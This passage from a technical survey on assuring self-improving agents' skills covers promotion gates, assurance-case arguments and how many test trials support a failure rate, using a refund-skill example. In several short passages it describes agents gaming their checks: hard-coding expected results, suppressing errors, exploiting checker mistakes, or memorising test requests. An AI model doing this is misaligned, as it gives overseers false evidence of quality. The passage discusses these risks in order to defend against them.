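Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FINSKILLOPS*, take a harder line on regressions. Their system answers questions about the reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. When it makes the same kind of mistake often enough, such as using figures from the wrong year, a language model writes a skill to prevent it. The skill is a written instruction with conditions for when to apply it. Three things must be true before it enters service:

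- Accuracy rises on questions that previously produced this kind of mistake.
- Every answer in a protected set that was correct before is still correct.
- The skill never activates on a set of negative controls, which are questions outside its intended scope.

Negative controls catch a fault that neither earlier gate tests for. A skill for aligning reporting periods might work very well on questions about a single year but do harm on questions that compare several. For the refund skill, the controls could include a customer who wants to exchange a shirt and another who only asks how long refunds take, and the skill fails if it activates for either.

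Over 12 rounds of updates, Ma and colleagues' system proposed 33 skills and promoted six. Five candidates failed on the protected set, where they broke a total of seven answers. One rejected skill made the system break questions into steps. This helped with the complicated questions it was written for, but it also split up simple ones and misdirected the search for evidence. On a separate set of 200 questions not used in the gate, the share of answers that were not fully correct fell from 20.0 to 12.5 percent.

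Ma and colleagues also tested the system without the protected set. The new skills then did better on the mistakes they targeted, but three regressions got through, and the overall score on their own benchmark was 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale. On two public benchmarks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The protected set clearly helped on questions like those it contained, but its benefit elsewhere is less clear.

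A rule of zero regressions is easy to explain to a manager, but it can reject harmless skills because language models' outputs vary randomly. If a system has 100 protected answers, and each has a 1 percent chance of coming out wrong on any rerun whatever skill is installed, a harmless candidate would fail about 63 percent of the time. A team can rerun the doubtful cases or tolerate a few regressions, as SAGE does. A clean result doesn't prove a skill is harmless either, since a skill that breaks one answer in 100 would still have about a 30 percent chance of passing all 120 protected cases.

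### Testing a skill's own description of success

*SKILL-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) represents each skill as a contract that experience can refute. The contract contains the procedure, the conditions under which the skill applies, and criteria for what an observer should see if the agent follows it properly. A refund contract, for example, might require the agent to look up the order before issuing the refund. The criteria are probably too loose if runs that meet all of them keep failing, and too strict if successful runs violate them.

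When such a conflict appears, a language model proposes a revision, and Skill-V's evidence gate tests the new criteria on records of past runs by using them to predict whether each run succeeded. The revision fails if it disagrees with the outcomes more often than the old version did, rejects a larger share of successful runs, or has lower balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight. If the revision changes a mandatory criterion, at least one of these measures must also improve.

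Without the gate, the system adopted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse. With the gate, it adopted 10, none of which made any measure worse, but this was guaranteed because the gate rejects any revision that does. The agent's success rate on ALFWorld is more informative. It was 75.0 percent without the gate and 95.3 percent with it.

The gate has two weaknesses. It scores the contract against old records without running the agent again, so a change to the procedure goes untested until the agent next uses the skill. It also applies only to revisions, so new skills become available immediately, before anyone has written testable criteria for them. The experiments suggest that this is risky. An agent that added new skills but never revised any succeeded 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for one that kept its original library.

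### Promotion by use and by stages

All the gates so far simply accept or reject a skill. *SKILLFORGE* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) promotes skills in stages instead. A new skill starts as "trial" and becomes "active" after a minimum number of uses, whether or not those uses succeeded. An active skill becomes "stable" once the agent has used it often enough and at least 70 percent of the attempts succeeded. If a stable skill's success rate later drops, the system demotes it to active, and can retire it if the rate is below 40 percent.

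The agent can already use a skill during its trial, so "promotion" is a little misleading here. The first real test comes when the system has enough data to retire the skill. This is sensible in a simulator, where a failed attempt uses a few seconds of computing, but in a shop the agent would be handling real refunds during the trial.

The success rate also doesn't show whether a skill helped, because it covers only tasks where the agent had the skill available, with no comparison to the same tasks done without it. A useless skill that the agent retrieves only for easy requests would have a high success rate. When several skills are available during a task, they all get the same credit or blame. Ge and colleagues checked this shortcut with the more careful method of removing skills one at a time, and the results matched 93 percent of the retirement decisions.

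Their most useful finding for promotion is that 57.2 percent of the 318 retirements they recorded were of skills that had once been stable. The underlying model had kept training, and instructions that helped it early on later hindered it. They trained each configuration only once, with a small model, so the exact share may not carry over to other agents. Still, the finding is a reason to check even skills with a good record again after the model changes.

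The career ladder gives each skill one status. Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026), in *Holding a Steady Course*, give a status to each claim within a skill. Their system, KEEL, comes largely from Microsoft and has five statuses:

- **Draft:** the agent only partly succeeded, or there is no direct evidence that the procedure works. The agent cannot see the claim yet.
- **Provisional:** a run supports the claim, or a run on another task has backed up a draft. The agent may now use it.
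- **Confirmed:** the agent used the claim later and the relevant checks passed.
- **Contradicted:** direct evidence counts against the claim, so the system hides it but keeps the record.
- **Retired:** a corrected claim has replaced it, or a newer version of the skill has left it out.

KEEL is the closest of the 2026 systems to an assurance case. A refund skill might contain a confirmed claim that the payment system accepts amounts in cents and a provisional claim that it rejects duplicate requests. If the provisional claim turns out to be false, KEEL can withdraw it without discarding everything else. KEEL also treats a passed check as support only for the property it tested.

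However, the standard for each step is low. One later success can be enough to confirm a claim, which is weak evidence by the standards of aircraft certification. KEEL also relies on a language model to determine which of the agent's actions explain which test results, and the benefit depends heavily on the model. On a benchmark of 166 tasks, KEEL raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 44.0 to 65.7 percent but lowered that of the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 from 37.3 to 28.9 percent. Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble both using the extra knowledge and analysing the evidence correctly.

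Li finds that more capable systems increasingly admit skills in stages and can quarantine a candidate or roll it back. The thresholds can be crude. One system, PSN, tentatively reorganises its library and reverses the change if success on three recent tasks drops by more than 20 percent. If the agent had been solving all three, a single failure is a drop of 33 percent, so one unlucky run can undo a good change. PSN would also keep a harmful change that didn't affect those three tasks.

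### Harm, scope and the checker

A candidate that passes a comparative gate such as SAGE has done better than the incumbent on a sample of tasks. This comparison is useful, and JSP 936 allows a similar one for some military AI, but it doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is tolerable. FinSkillOps clearly improved its rate of flawed answers, but the rate was still 12.5 percent, or one answer in eight, which a student might accept but an auditor would not.

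The gates mostly count errors without regard to their size. In SAGE, a regression that overpays a customer by $5 counts the same as one that overpays by $5,000. The protected set in FinSkillOps includes high-risk questions, which helps, but someone still has to decide what counts as high risk. A shop could put requests near the $100 limit and requests that need approval in their own protected set, allow no regressions there, and set a looser cap for everything else.

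Passing a test also shows only that a skill works on the kinds of tasks tested. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well skills carry over from the tasks on which an agent learned them. Agents practised on three versions of a task and could revise their skills. The researchers then froze the skills and set three harder versions. One placed the task inside a broader request, one offered a tempting shortcut, and one required several skills at once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with skills written by people and revised them after failures. When it repeated the practice tasks, its success rate was 51.1 percent, compared with 37.8 percent for the same model without skills. On the harder versions, it scored 38.9 percent with or without the skills.

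A gate whose validation tasks looked like the practice tasks would probably have approved those revisions. On the harder versions, success rose from 40.0 to 46.7 percent for the broader requests and fell from 50.0 to 43.3 percent for the tasks with shortcuts. Each change amounts to two tasks out of 30, so neither means much alone, but neither set shows the 13-point gain from practice.

An approval should also say which model it covers, because a skill that helps one model can hurt another. Tang and colleagues took spreadsheet skills that a small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, had developed for itself and gave them to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The skills had raised the small model's score from 14.6 to 21.1 percent, but they lowered Gemini's from 50.5 to 18.1 percent. They contained workarounds, such as writing Python commands on a single line, that helped the small model avoid errors but stopped the larger one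 from writing complete scripts. Other skills transferred very well, and some even worked better than those a model had developed for itself, so a shop can't assume either result.

Finally, every gate depends on the grader that marks the answers. Li describes the usual trade-off. Running code against tests is precise but checks only what the tests cover, whereas a language model can judge more kinds of quality but may drift or reward the wrong things. FinSkillOps uses a language model as its judge, and Ma and colleagues compared the model's verdicts on 150 answers with those of two people from their own team. Agreement on whether an answer was correct was 0.83 and 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement, but the rule of zero regressions can block only the regressions that this judge detects.

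Some gates rely even more on judgement. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that first checks that a candidate's code runs, then scores it on five qualities, including how clear its concept is and when it activates. The candidate is admitted if its weighted total reaches 0.60, or 0.75 if it addresses a new kind of failure. Usefulness in validation counts for 0.15 of the total, so a candidate with full marks for everything else could enter the library with a score of 0.85 and no demonstrated usefulness.

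Lei and colleagues describe a more careful checker that combines tests the task openly describes, hidden tests for unusual cases, and an inspection of how the agent got its answer. The inspection looks for tricks such as writing the expected result directly into the code or suppressing error messages. Few organisations will build all of this for every skill, but the need for it grows with the number of candidates. An agent that proposes hundreds of edits and keeps the highest scorers will tend to keep edits that scored well by luck or by exploiting the checker's mistakes.

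A larger test sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct a checker's errors. Suppose the shop's checker marks a refund as correct whenever the payment system confirms a payment. A candidate that sometimes pays twice will look better than an incumbent that sometimes times out, because a double payment still produces a confirmation. The difference might not reach significance with 20 test requests, but it would with 2,000, and the shop would then have strong statistical evidence for installing the wrong skill.

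## Writing the promotion claim and its argument

The shop's checker tested whether the payment system confirmed a payment. The shop wanted each customer with a valid request to receive the right amount once, but nobody had written that down. An assurance case starts with the claim, because the claim determines what the tests have to show.

### Making the claim precise

Nobody can test the statement "the refund skill works". It leaves open which requests the skill handles, under which policy and with how many mistakes, so it is compatible with almost any result. Cho and Gupta propose replacing such statements with a "warranted reuse claim", which has six parts:

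WRC = ⟨s, c, φ, E, A, D⟩

Here, s is one exact version of the skill, c is the context in which the agent will use it, and φ is the statement being claimed. E is a dated record of the evidence, A is the list of assumptions, and D is the list of defeaters, which are specific reasons the claim might fail. The proposal is still untested, but it is useful as a form that somebody has to fill in.

The context alone has nine fields. Here they are for the refund skill, with the skill version added at the top and an acceptable failure rate at the bottom:

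| Field | Refund skill |
|---|---|
| Skill version | Version 7 |
| Goal | Pay the right amount once to each customer entitled to a refund |
| Inputs | Written requests in English for refunds of up to $100 |
| Model | One named version of the language model and of the software that runs it |
| Tools | Order database and payment system |
| Permissions | Read orders and issue refunds |
| Side effects | At most one payment and one log entry per request |
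| Policy and software versions | Region A's refund policy, version 1; payment interface, version 3 |
| Severity of failure | A loss of up to $100, or a customer left unpaid |
| Environment | Normal trading, with order records up to date |
| Acceptable rate | At most one wrong payment per 1,000 requests |

Cho and Gupta have no field for the acceptable rate, so an author would have to put it into φ. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on assuring robots, does list acceptable risk among the things a top-level claim should identify, along with who has authority over the system. For the shop, that means who can approve an exception or switch the skill off.

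The claim is now that version 7 of the refund skill, used as the table describes, makes a wrong payment in at most one in 1,000 requests. From this, a manager can calculate that if no wrong payment can exceed $100, the expected loss is at most 10 cents per request.

No number of successful tests could establish that the refund skill never makes a wrong payment, and a single wrong payment would refute that claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) explain that a developer can make a very strong claim that deserves less confidence, or a weaker one that deserves more. They contrast a claim of no cyber risk at all with a limit on the probability of damage above a stated amount.

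The other fields matter even when the skill stays the same. Cho and Gupta describe a reporting skill that passes its tests with read-only access to a test system, then runs on the live system with permission to delete records, which the tests did not cover. They also warn that their list may be incomplete and that a missing field can invalidate a claim. One important field they might have added is the set of other skills installed alongside the new one.

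### Usefulness, harm and damage to other skills

The claim about wrong payments covers only harm. A skill that refuses every request makes no wrong payments, so promotion also needs a claim, with its own evidence, that the skill is useful. A third claim is needed that installing the skill does not damage the skills the agent already has.

A skill is not necessarily useful. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) compared agents with and without skills on software engineering tasks and found that skills raised the average pass rate only from 76.59 to 76.93 percent. In *GDPevo*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits on business tasks. Their agents learned skills from five tasks in one business setting and then attempted five new tasks in the same setting. Accuracy rose by 2.6 to 16.4 percentage points, depending on the agent and the kind of feedback it learned from.

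The benefit often disappeared when skills were used outside the area they came from. Zhou and colleagues took skills distilled from worked answers in customer management, resource planning and finance, and tried each area's skills in the other two. Accuracy fell in five of the six combinations, by up to 5 points. The individual figures are rough because the study used only one group of tasks per area, but a claim that a skill is useful still has to name the tasks it helps with.

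For harm, the robot survey separates four outcomes that an ordinary success rate runs together:

- Safe success: the skill pays a valid refund and follows the approval rule.
- Safe failure: the skill cannot find the order and hands the request to a clerk.
- Unsafe success: the skill pays a customer who is owed the money but skips the supervisor's approval.
- Unsafe failure: the skill pays the wrong person.

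Suppose one candidate completes 90 of 100 requests but breaks a rule in eight of those 90, while another completes 85 and breaks no rules. The first candidate ranks higher if the gate counts completed requests, but the second ranks higher, by 85% to 82%, on the survey's main measure, the share of trials that end in safe success.

Damage to other skills is harder to see, because it can occur on tasks unrelated to the new skill. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, ran three agents on two sets of office tasks, first without skills and then with each of three skill libraries. Across the 18 comparisons, the libraries fixed 553 failures and broke 324 tasks that the agents had solved without them. Every library broke at least two. Tank and Nama ran each task only once per condition, so chance probably accounts for some of the fixes and breakages.

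An agent usually sees a short description of every installed skill at every step, and opens a skill's full instructions only when it decides to use it. On questions about financial documents, Tank and Nama attributed 14 of the 81 regressions to descriptions of skills that the agent never opened. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was nine of 13. The negative controls in FinSkillOps test only whether a skill activates, so they would miss this kind of regression, but a protected set of old answers could catch it.

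How the agent loads its library also affects its performance. In *EconSkills* (2026), a web agent succeeded on 28.1 percent of tasks with no skills, 11.4 percent when given all 50 skills at once, and 28.3 percent when given a small selection retrieved for each task. A claim of no damage should therefore specify which other skills are present and how the agent retrieves them. A bad promotion can also harm skills that do not exist yet. In *SkillFlow* (2026), incorrect early skills kept lowering agents' performance on later tasks.

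### Five kinds of argument step

With the claims written down, the author can work downwards to the evidence. Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), is a stricter way of doing this. Bloomfield helped found Adelard, the firm behind the CAE notation. In ordinary assurance cases, an argument step can take any form. Assurance 2.0 allows only five, which Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived from the structure of real cases:

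- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The skill is safe enough" becomes "at most one wrong payment per 1,000 requests".
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, such as a test account in place of the live one.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation works out a value from other values, or proves it.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test result, review or other item of evidence.

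Concretion usually comes near the top of the argument and evidence at the bottom. Between them, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) distinguishes a measured claim, which states what the evidence measured, from a useful claim, which states what the author wants to conclude. Getting from the measured claim "The skill paid the right amount in all 300 test requests" to the useful claim "The skill pays the right amount in region A" takes a separate substitution step. People tend to skip that step because the two sentences sound alike.

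Most steps also need a sideclaim, such as the claim that the press's hazard list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims and the sideclaim together to guarantee the larger claim. If they only make it likely, something is missing, and the gap may hide a fault. An author who cannot yet close the gap can add an unsupported sideclaim that reads "something missing here" as a reminder.

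One of their own examples concerns testing. Adapted to the refund skill, it reads:

1. Claim: the test results for version 7 are a reliable guide to how it handles new requests of the same kind.
2. Smaller claim: the checker marks every result correctly.
3. Smaller claim: the test procedure is sound, with a clean account for each request.
4. Smaller claim: the version tested is the version that the shop will install.
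5. Sideclaim: nothing else could make the results misleading.

Suppose the agent read the test requests while revising the skill. Nodes 2, 3 and 4 are still true, but the skill may contain answers to those requests and do badly on new ones. The sideclaim is false, so the step fails. The author can repair the step by adding a smaller claim that the agent never had access to the tests, and then has to look for other threats of the same kind. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this search to hazard analysis.

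The smaller claims need the same scrutiny. In Bloomfield and Rushby's version, the evidence for the checker is that it performed well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, even slightly, that record is weak evidence that the checker applies the new ones correctly. The same is true of a refund checker validated before the shop required supervisors' approval.

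A sideclaim like node 5 is very hard to prove. The strict format puts the remaining uncertainty in one sentence that a reviewer can challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the premises of such an argument are plausible rather than certain. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) is also limited mainly to conventional systems, which their developers understand almost completely. A skill stored as code can be understood nearly that well, but a trained policy cannot.

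### Dividing a claim

The most familiar way to divide a claim about harm is by hazard, as in the industrial press example. The sideclaim then requires that the author has listed every hazard and considered them both individually and in combination. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) make this approach quantitative in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They start with a systematic hazard study, then use a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard) to derive a target for the learned component from the target for the whole system.

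Suppose the hazard is refunding a customer who is not entitled to it, and the shop will tolerate this in one request per 1,000. One request in 20 is invalid, and a separate check stops nine out of ten wrong approvals. If the skill wrongly approves a share e of the invalid requests, the rate of wrong payments is 1/20 × e × 1/10. The shop therefore meets its target as long as e is no more than one in five.

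That lax requirement depends on the sideclaim that the check stops nine out of ten of this skill's mistakes. If the skill and the check use the same language model, they may misread the same requests. In the worst case, the check stops none of the mistakes, and the shop pays wrongly on one request in 100.

An author can also divide a claim by operating condition, such as region, amount or type of order. The sideclaim is that the conditions cover every request within the claim's scope. A claim about an overall rate also depends on the mix of requests staying about the same. Say the refund skill pays wrongly in one of 2,000 ordinary requests, but in one of 50 requests about partly returned orders. If partly returned orders make up 2 percent of requests, the overall rate is about 0.9 per 1,000, which is acceptable. If they rise to 10 percent after Christmas, the rate is about 2.5 per 1,000,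 even though the skill has not changed. Setting a separate limit for each type of order would avoid this problem.

Dividing a claim by component lets engineers test each part separately and reuse the results. The sideclaim is that the parts also work together, which can be false even when each part passes its own tests. For example, a refund skill might look up an amount in dollars and pass it to a payment step that expects cents, so a customer owed $80 gets 80 cents.

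Some interference between skills is harder to find than mismatched units. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) describes such interference between skills stored as soft prompts, which are learned numbers added to a language model's input. Skills that worked alone, and still worked when the researchers inserted neutral material, could fail in combination. Replacing a skill with another implementation that was equally good on its own also sometimes broke compatibility. The experiment was controlled and used small operations, and skills written as text or code may behave differently, but the results are a reason to retest combinations after replacing one skill with a better version.

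For conventional software, Hawkins, Miyazawa and colleagues, in *Assurance Cases for Block-configurable Software*, make the sideclaim easier to check. They formally derive what each component requires to run correctly and build a modular case on those preconditions, so engineers can rearrange the components and reuse much of the argument. In the refund example, "the amount is in cents" would be such a precondition. Skills written as instructions also have preconditions, but an agent may not know what they are.

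### A staged method for learned components

The University of York's method, AMLAS, builds the argument while the learned component is still in development. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the team fills in part of the safety case. The method translates to a refund skill roughly as follows:

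| Stage | What the team does | For the refund skill |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Decides which safety requirements the learned component must meet | The payment account enforces the $100 limit; the skill must judge who is entitled to a refund |
| Requirements | Rewrites them in terms that developers can implement and test | Pay only if the order exists, the policy allows a refund and nobody has paid one |
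| Data | Collects data that is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Past requests, with enough unusual ones |
| Learning | Builds and tests the model | The agent practises and writes the skill |
| Verification | Tests the result against the requirements | A separate team uses requests that the agent has not seen |
| Deployment | Tests the component inside the whole system | The skill runs with the shop's real software |

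The requirements stage involves the most translation. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. Developers cannot train a model on that requirement directly, so they translate it into a requirement that the box the model draws around each pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.

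AMLAS explicitly assumes that the safety requirements for the learned component are correct, and leaves the argument for their correctness to the safety case for the whole system. DO-178C makes much the same assumption about airliner software. A learned skill may have no wider safety case, in which case the team promoting the skill has to justify the requirements itself.

The original AMLAS method focuses on models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Agents often learn by acting and seeing what happens, which is closer to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning. The learner generates its own data, so the data stage produces three plans instead of datasets: one for training, one for the developers' tests and one for verification. An independent team writes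 the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it. With a self-improving agent, the verification plan would have to be stored where the agent cannot read it.

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 percent of missions.

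| Result | Developers' test, 1,000 trials | Verification, 500 random trials | Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average time in unsafe zones | 15.9 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Missions with a collision | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appeared to meet all three requirements until the verification team started it close to the obstacle, where it failed two of them. Imrie and colleagues recommended going back to the data stage. An argument divided by operating condition would have required a separate result for this situation from the start.

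But the general tests do not establish the claim about unsafe zones either. The requirement limits the time on a mission to 20 steps, but the team measured the average over all missions. That average was 16, yet a large minority of missions could still have lasted well over 20 steps. Specialists in assurance missed this gap between a measured claim and a useful one in their own worked example. A written substitution step, with the sideclaim that no mission is much longer than the average, might have exposed it.

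### Reusing an argument for hundreds of skills

An argument that covers a whole class of skills needs blanks for the details of each one. Safety engineers call such a reusable argument a pattern, and AMLAS supplies one for each stage. Bloomfield and Rushby propose "theories", which are self-contained arguments for particular methods or subsystems, ideally certified in advance. Software could then assemble much of a new case from a library of theories. Bloomfield and Rushby would like standards bodies to publish theories instead of guidelines.

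*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers patterns for situations that older safety cases fit badly. Developers may discover what a model can do only after training it, there may be no agreed right answer to test against, or a supplier may update the underlying model without telling the system's owner. When there is no agreed right answer, one pattern compares the AI system with the process it would replace. The paper's example is a system that evaluates bids for government contracts. A shop could use the same comparison for a skill that decides whether a damaged item deserves a partial refund, since experienced clerks often disagree about that.

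Patterns save work, but they also make it easy to produce a wrong argument that looks complete. For example, a pattern for small refunds might have blanks for the skill's name, the limit and the payment system, while its argument about harm relies on staff finding mistakes overnight and cancelling the payments before they settle. If an agent then learns to refund customers by instant transfer, software can still fill in every blank. The test results may be genuine, but the argument no longer shows that losses are limited, because nobody can cancel an instant transfer.

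The pattern should have included "staff can cancel payments until the next morning" as a sideclaim for somebody to check each time. This is a practical way to follow Menon and colleagues' warning against reusing approved patterns without adapting them. Many such conditions are yes-or-no questions that software can answer from the payment system's settings. An unknown answer should count as a no. Cho and Gupta similarly hold that old evidence gives no support in a new context until somebody has shown that it is relevant.

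A mistake in a pattern also affects every skill promoted under it. If 300 skills rely on overnight cancellation and the payment provider stops offering it, all 300 arguments fail on the same day. The shop needs a record of which skills use which pattern so it can suspend the affected skills together.

### Arguing that an ability is absent

AI developers have used similar structures for whole models. *Safety case template for frontier AI* starts with the claim that releasing a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides it into claims about known and novel kinds of attack. For known attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the model helps a technically skilled person with no hacking expertise to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice in cybersecurity. The developer then chooses tasks that test the necessary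 abilities and argues that the model does too poorly on them to help the attacker.

The argument depends heavily on two sideclaims. The first is that the list includes the easiest ways to cause serious harm, so a model that fails at those is unlikely to manage anything harder. The second is that the test tasks are representative, because a model could fail a set of hacking puzzles and still be useful to a real attacker. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so for those the template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case.

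The template is meant to show that the model lacks an ability even without safeguards. A refund skill has to be able to pay money, so the shop cannot use that argument for the main risk. It can still argue that the skill is unable to pay more than $100, because the payment account rejects larger amounts. The account limit is often better evidence than a test of the model, since it does not depend on how capable or well behaved the model is. But every payment must go through that account. If the agent can also issue store credit through another tool, the limit does not apply there and the claim is false.

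## How much testing is enough

A few tests are enough for an account limit, because the payment system enforces it the same way every time. The rest of the refund claim depends on how the skill interprets each request, so a few tests are weak evidence for it. The claim is that at most one request in 1,000 leads to a wrong payment, and the shop needs to know how many correct results would support that rate.

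### Counting clean trials

Suppose the shop runs n test requests and promotes the skill only if it handles every one correctly. A skill that gets a share p of requests wrong handles one request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The shop wants a skill with an unacceptable p to get through only rarely. If C is the confidence level, such as 95 percent, the chance of getting through should be at most 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives

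n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

and the shop rounds the answer up. At 95 percent, n is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% | Trials, no failures allowed | Trials, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 per billion hours | about 3 billion hours | about 4.7 billion hours |

The right-hand column comes from the binomial distribution. One permitted failure raises the cost by nearly 60 percent.

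The formula can also be used in reverse to show how little a small test suite establishes. Passing all 60 items in a test rules out only failure rates above about 5 percent. Passing all 10, the size of WikiSkill's smallest validation sets, rules out only rates above 26 percent. Voyager stores a skill after a single success, which rules out only rates above 95 percent.

A rule of no failures needs the fewest trials, but it rejects many good skills. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, the shop needs 299 trials without a failure, and a skill that fails only once in 1,000 requests has a 26 percent chance of failing at least one of them. With 473 trials and one permitted failure, that skill's chance of rejection drops to 8 percent. The shop has to choose between these plans before it starts. If it runs 299 trials and extends the test to 473 only after seeing a failure, a skill that fails once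 in 100 requests gets a second chance to pass, and it passes 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

The confidence level describes the test, not the probability that a skill that passed is good. Suppose an agent produces 100 candidates, of which 10 never fail and 90 fail once in 100 requests. All 10 good candidates pass 299 trials, and so do four or five of the bad ones. Nearly a third of the promoted skills are then bad, even though each one passed a test at 95 percent confidence. A reviewer judging how likely a claim is to be true also has to consider how good the candidates were before testing.

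### Drawing trials from real use

The formula works only if the trials resemble the requests the skill will get. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, require testers to select each test case with the same probability that it has of occurring in operation. Engineers call these probabilities the operational profile.

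Learned components need an operational profile as much as ordinary software does. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) defines a neural network's failure rate as the sum of the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. The rate therefore depends on both the network and its surroundings, just as the refund skill's failure rate depends on how many orders are partly returned.

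Dong and colleagues distinguish assessment testing, which estimates how often a component will fail, from debug testing, which looks for as many failures as possible. An agent that writes its own test cases is usually doing debug testing. Its tests may help find mistakes, but 299 requests the agent invented can't replace 299 that customers sent. The shop could draw a random sample from last month's requests, as long as the agent never practised on them.

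A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If partly returned orders make up 2 percent of requests, a sample of 299 will include about six. Six passes rule out only failure rates above 39 percent for that kind of order. A shop that sets a separate failure limit for partly returned orders has to test a separate sample of them.

For learned classifiers, such as a network that recognises objects under water, Dong and colleagues get more information from each test. They measure how often small changes to an input make the classifier wrong, then weight each neighbourhood of inputs by how likely it is in real use to estimate the probability that the classifier gets a random input wrong. A shop could do something similar by rewording each refund request in several ways, though a small change is harder to define for an email than for a picture.

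### The checker and the version

Bishop and colleagues also assume a perfect checker, one that reports a failure exactly when one occurs. If the shop's checker misses one mistake in five at random, 299 trials with no reported failures rule out only failure rates above about 1.25 percent. More trials make up for random misses, but not for a blind spot like the one that hid double payments.

The skill must also stay the same during and after the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it can make the software. If the skill fails trial 250 and the agent rewrites it, the shop has no failure-free trials of the new version yet. The same applies if the supplier replaces the underlying language model.

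### Failures that come in groups

The formula multiplies the probabilities of separate trials, so it assumes that the trials are independent, and often they aren't. Cho and Gupta correct for correlated tests with n / [1 + (n − 1)r], where n is the number of trials and r is the correlation between them. With r at 0.05, 300 trials count as about 19, and 19 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 15 percent. Adding trials barely helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 1/r, which here is 20. The correction describes how uncertain an average is, so it is only a rough guide for clean runs, but it shows that even a small correlation can make most of the trials redundant.

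In practice, some trials are much more alike than others. Suppose the 300 requests are 30 original requests with 10 wordings each, and results are correlated only between wordings of the same original, at 0.5. Each group of 10 then counts as about 1.8 independent trials, for a total of about 55. The shop would learn far more from 300 different original requests.

Failures can also cluster in time. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the examples of software whose internal state stays corrupted after a first failure and vehicles that make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. Their model includes both the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails if the previous one did.

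Good test results can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if the assessor wasn't confident enough beforehand. Suppose a shop's payment system is slow on one day in ten, and on those days a bad refund skill pays every customer twice. If the shop runs 10,000 trials in one day, the bad skill has a 90 percent chance of a clean run. A good skill that fails independently once in 10,000 requests has only a 37 percent chance. A very long clean run should therefore make an assessor slightly more suspicious if they already thought the bad skill was plausible.

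Salako and Zhao also find situations in which a few failures justify more confidence than none. A likely reason is that isolated failures among many successes are evidence against long runs of failures. In general, though, each extra failure greatly increases the testing required. In an earlier paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), they included doubts about independence in the calculation and found that ignoring them can make an assessment very optimistic. A shop can make its trials much less dependent on one another, without any mathematics, by spreading them over different days, customers and states of the payment system.

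### Repeated candidates on one test set

All these calculations are for one candidate tested once. When an agent submits many candidates to the same test set, at least one is more likely to score well by luck. Wang and colleagues found this effect, called the optimizer's curse, in acceptance gates.

The shop can allow for this if it knows how many candidates there will be. To keep the total risk at 5 percent across 20 candidates, each one may have only a 0.25 percent chance of passing undeservedly. For a failure rate of 1 in 100, each candidate then needs 597 trials instead of 299. With 100 candidates, each would need 757. Because the number rises slowly, a generous guess at the number of candidates adds relatively few trials to each.

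But this correction accounts only for candidates that pass by luck. It doesn't help if the agent can see which requests its last candidate failed and write the answers into the next one.

Using two sets of requests is safer. The agent can revise its skill against the first set as often as it likes, with a gate such as SAGE's paired test to choose the winner. The shop then runs the winner once on a second set the agent has never seen. If the winner fails and the agent tries again, the shop should draw fresh requests or count the new version as another candidate. A shop with few past requests may run out of fresh ones long before the agent has finished proposing new versions.

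### Claims too strong to test

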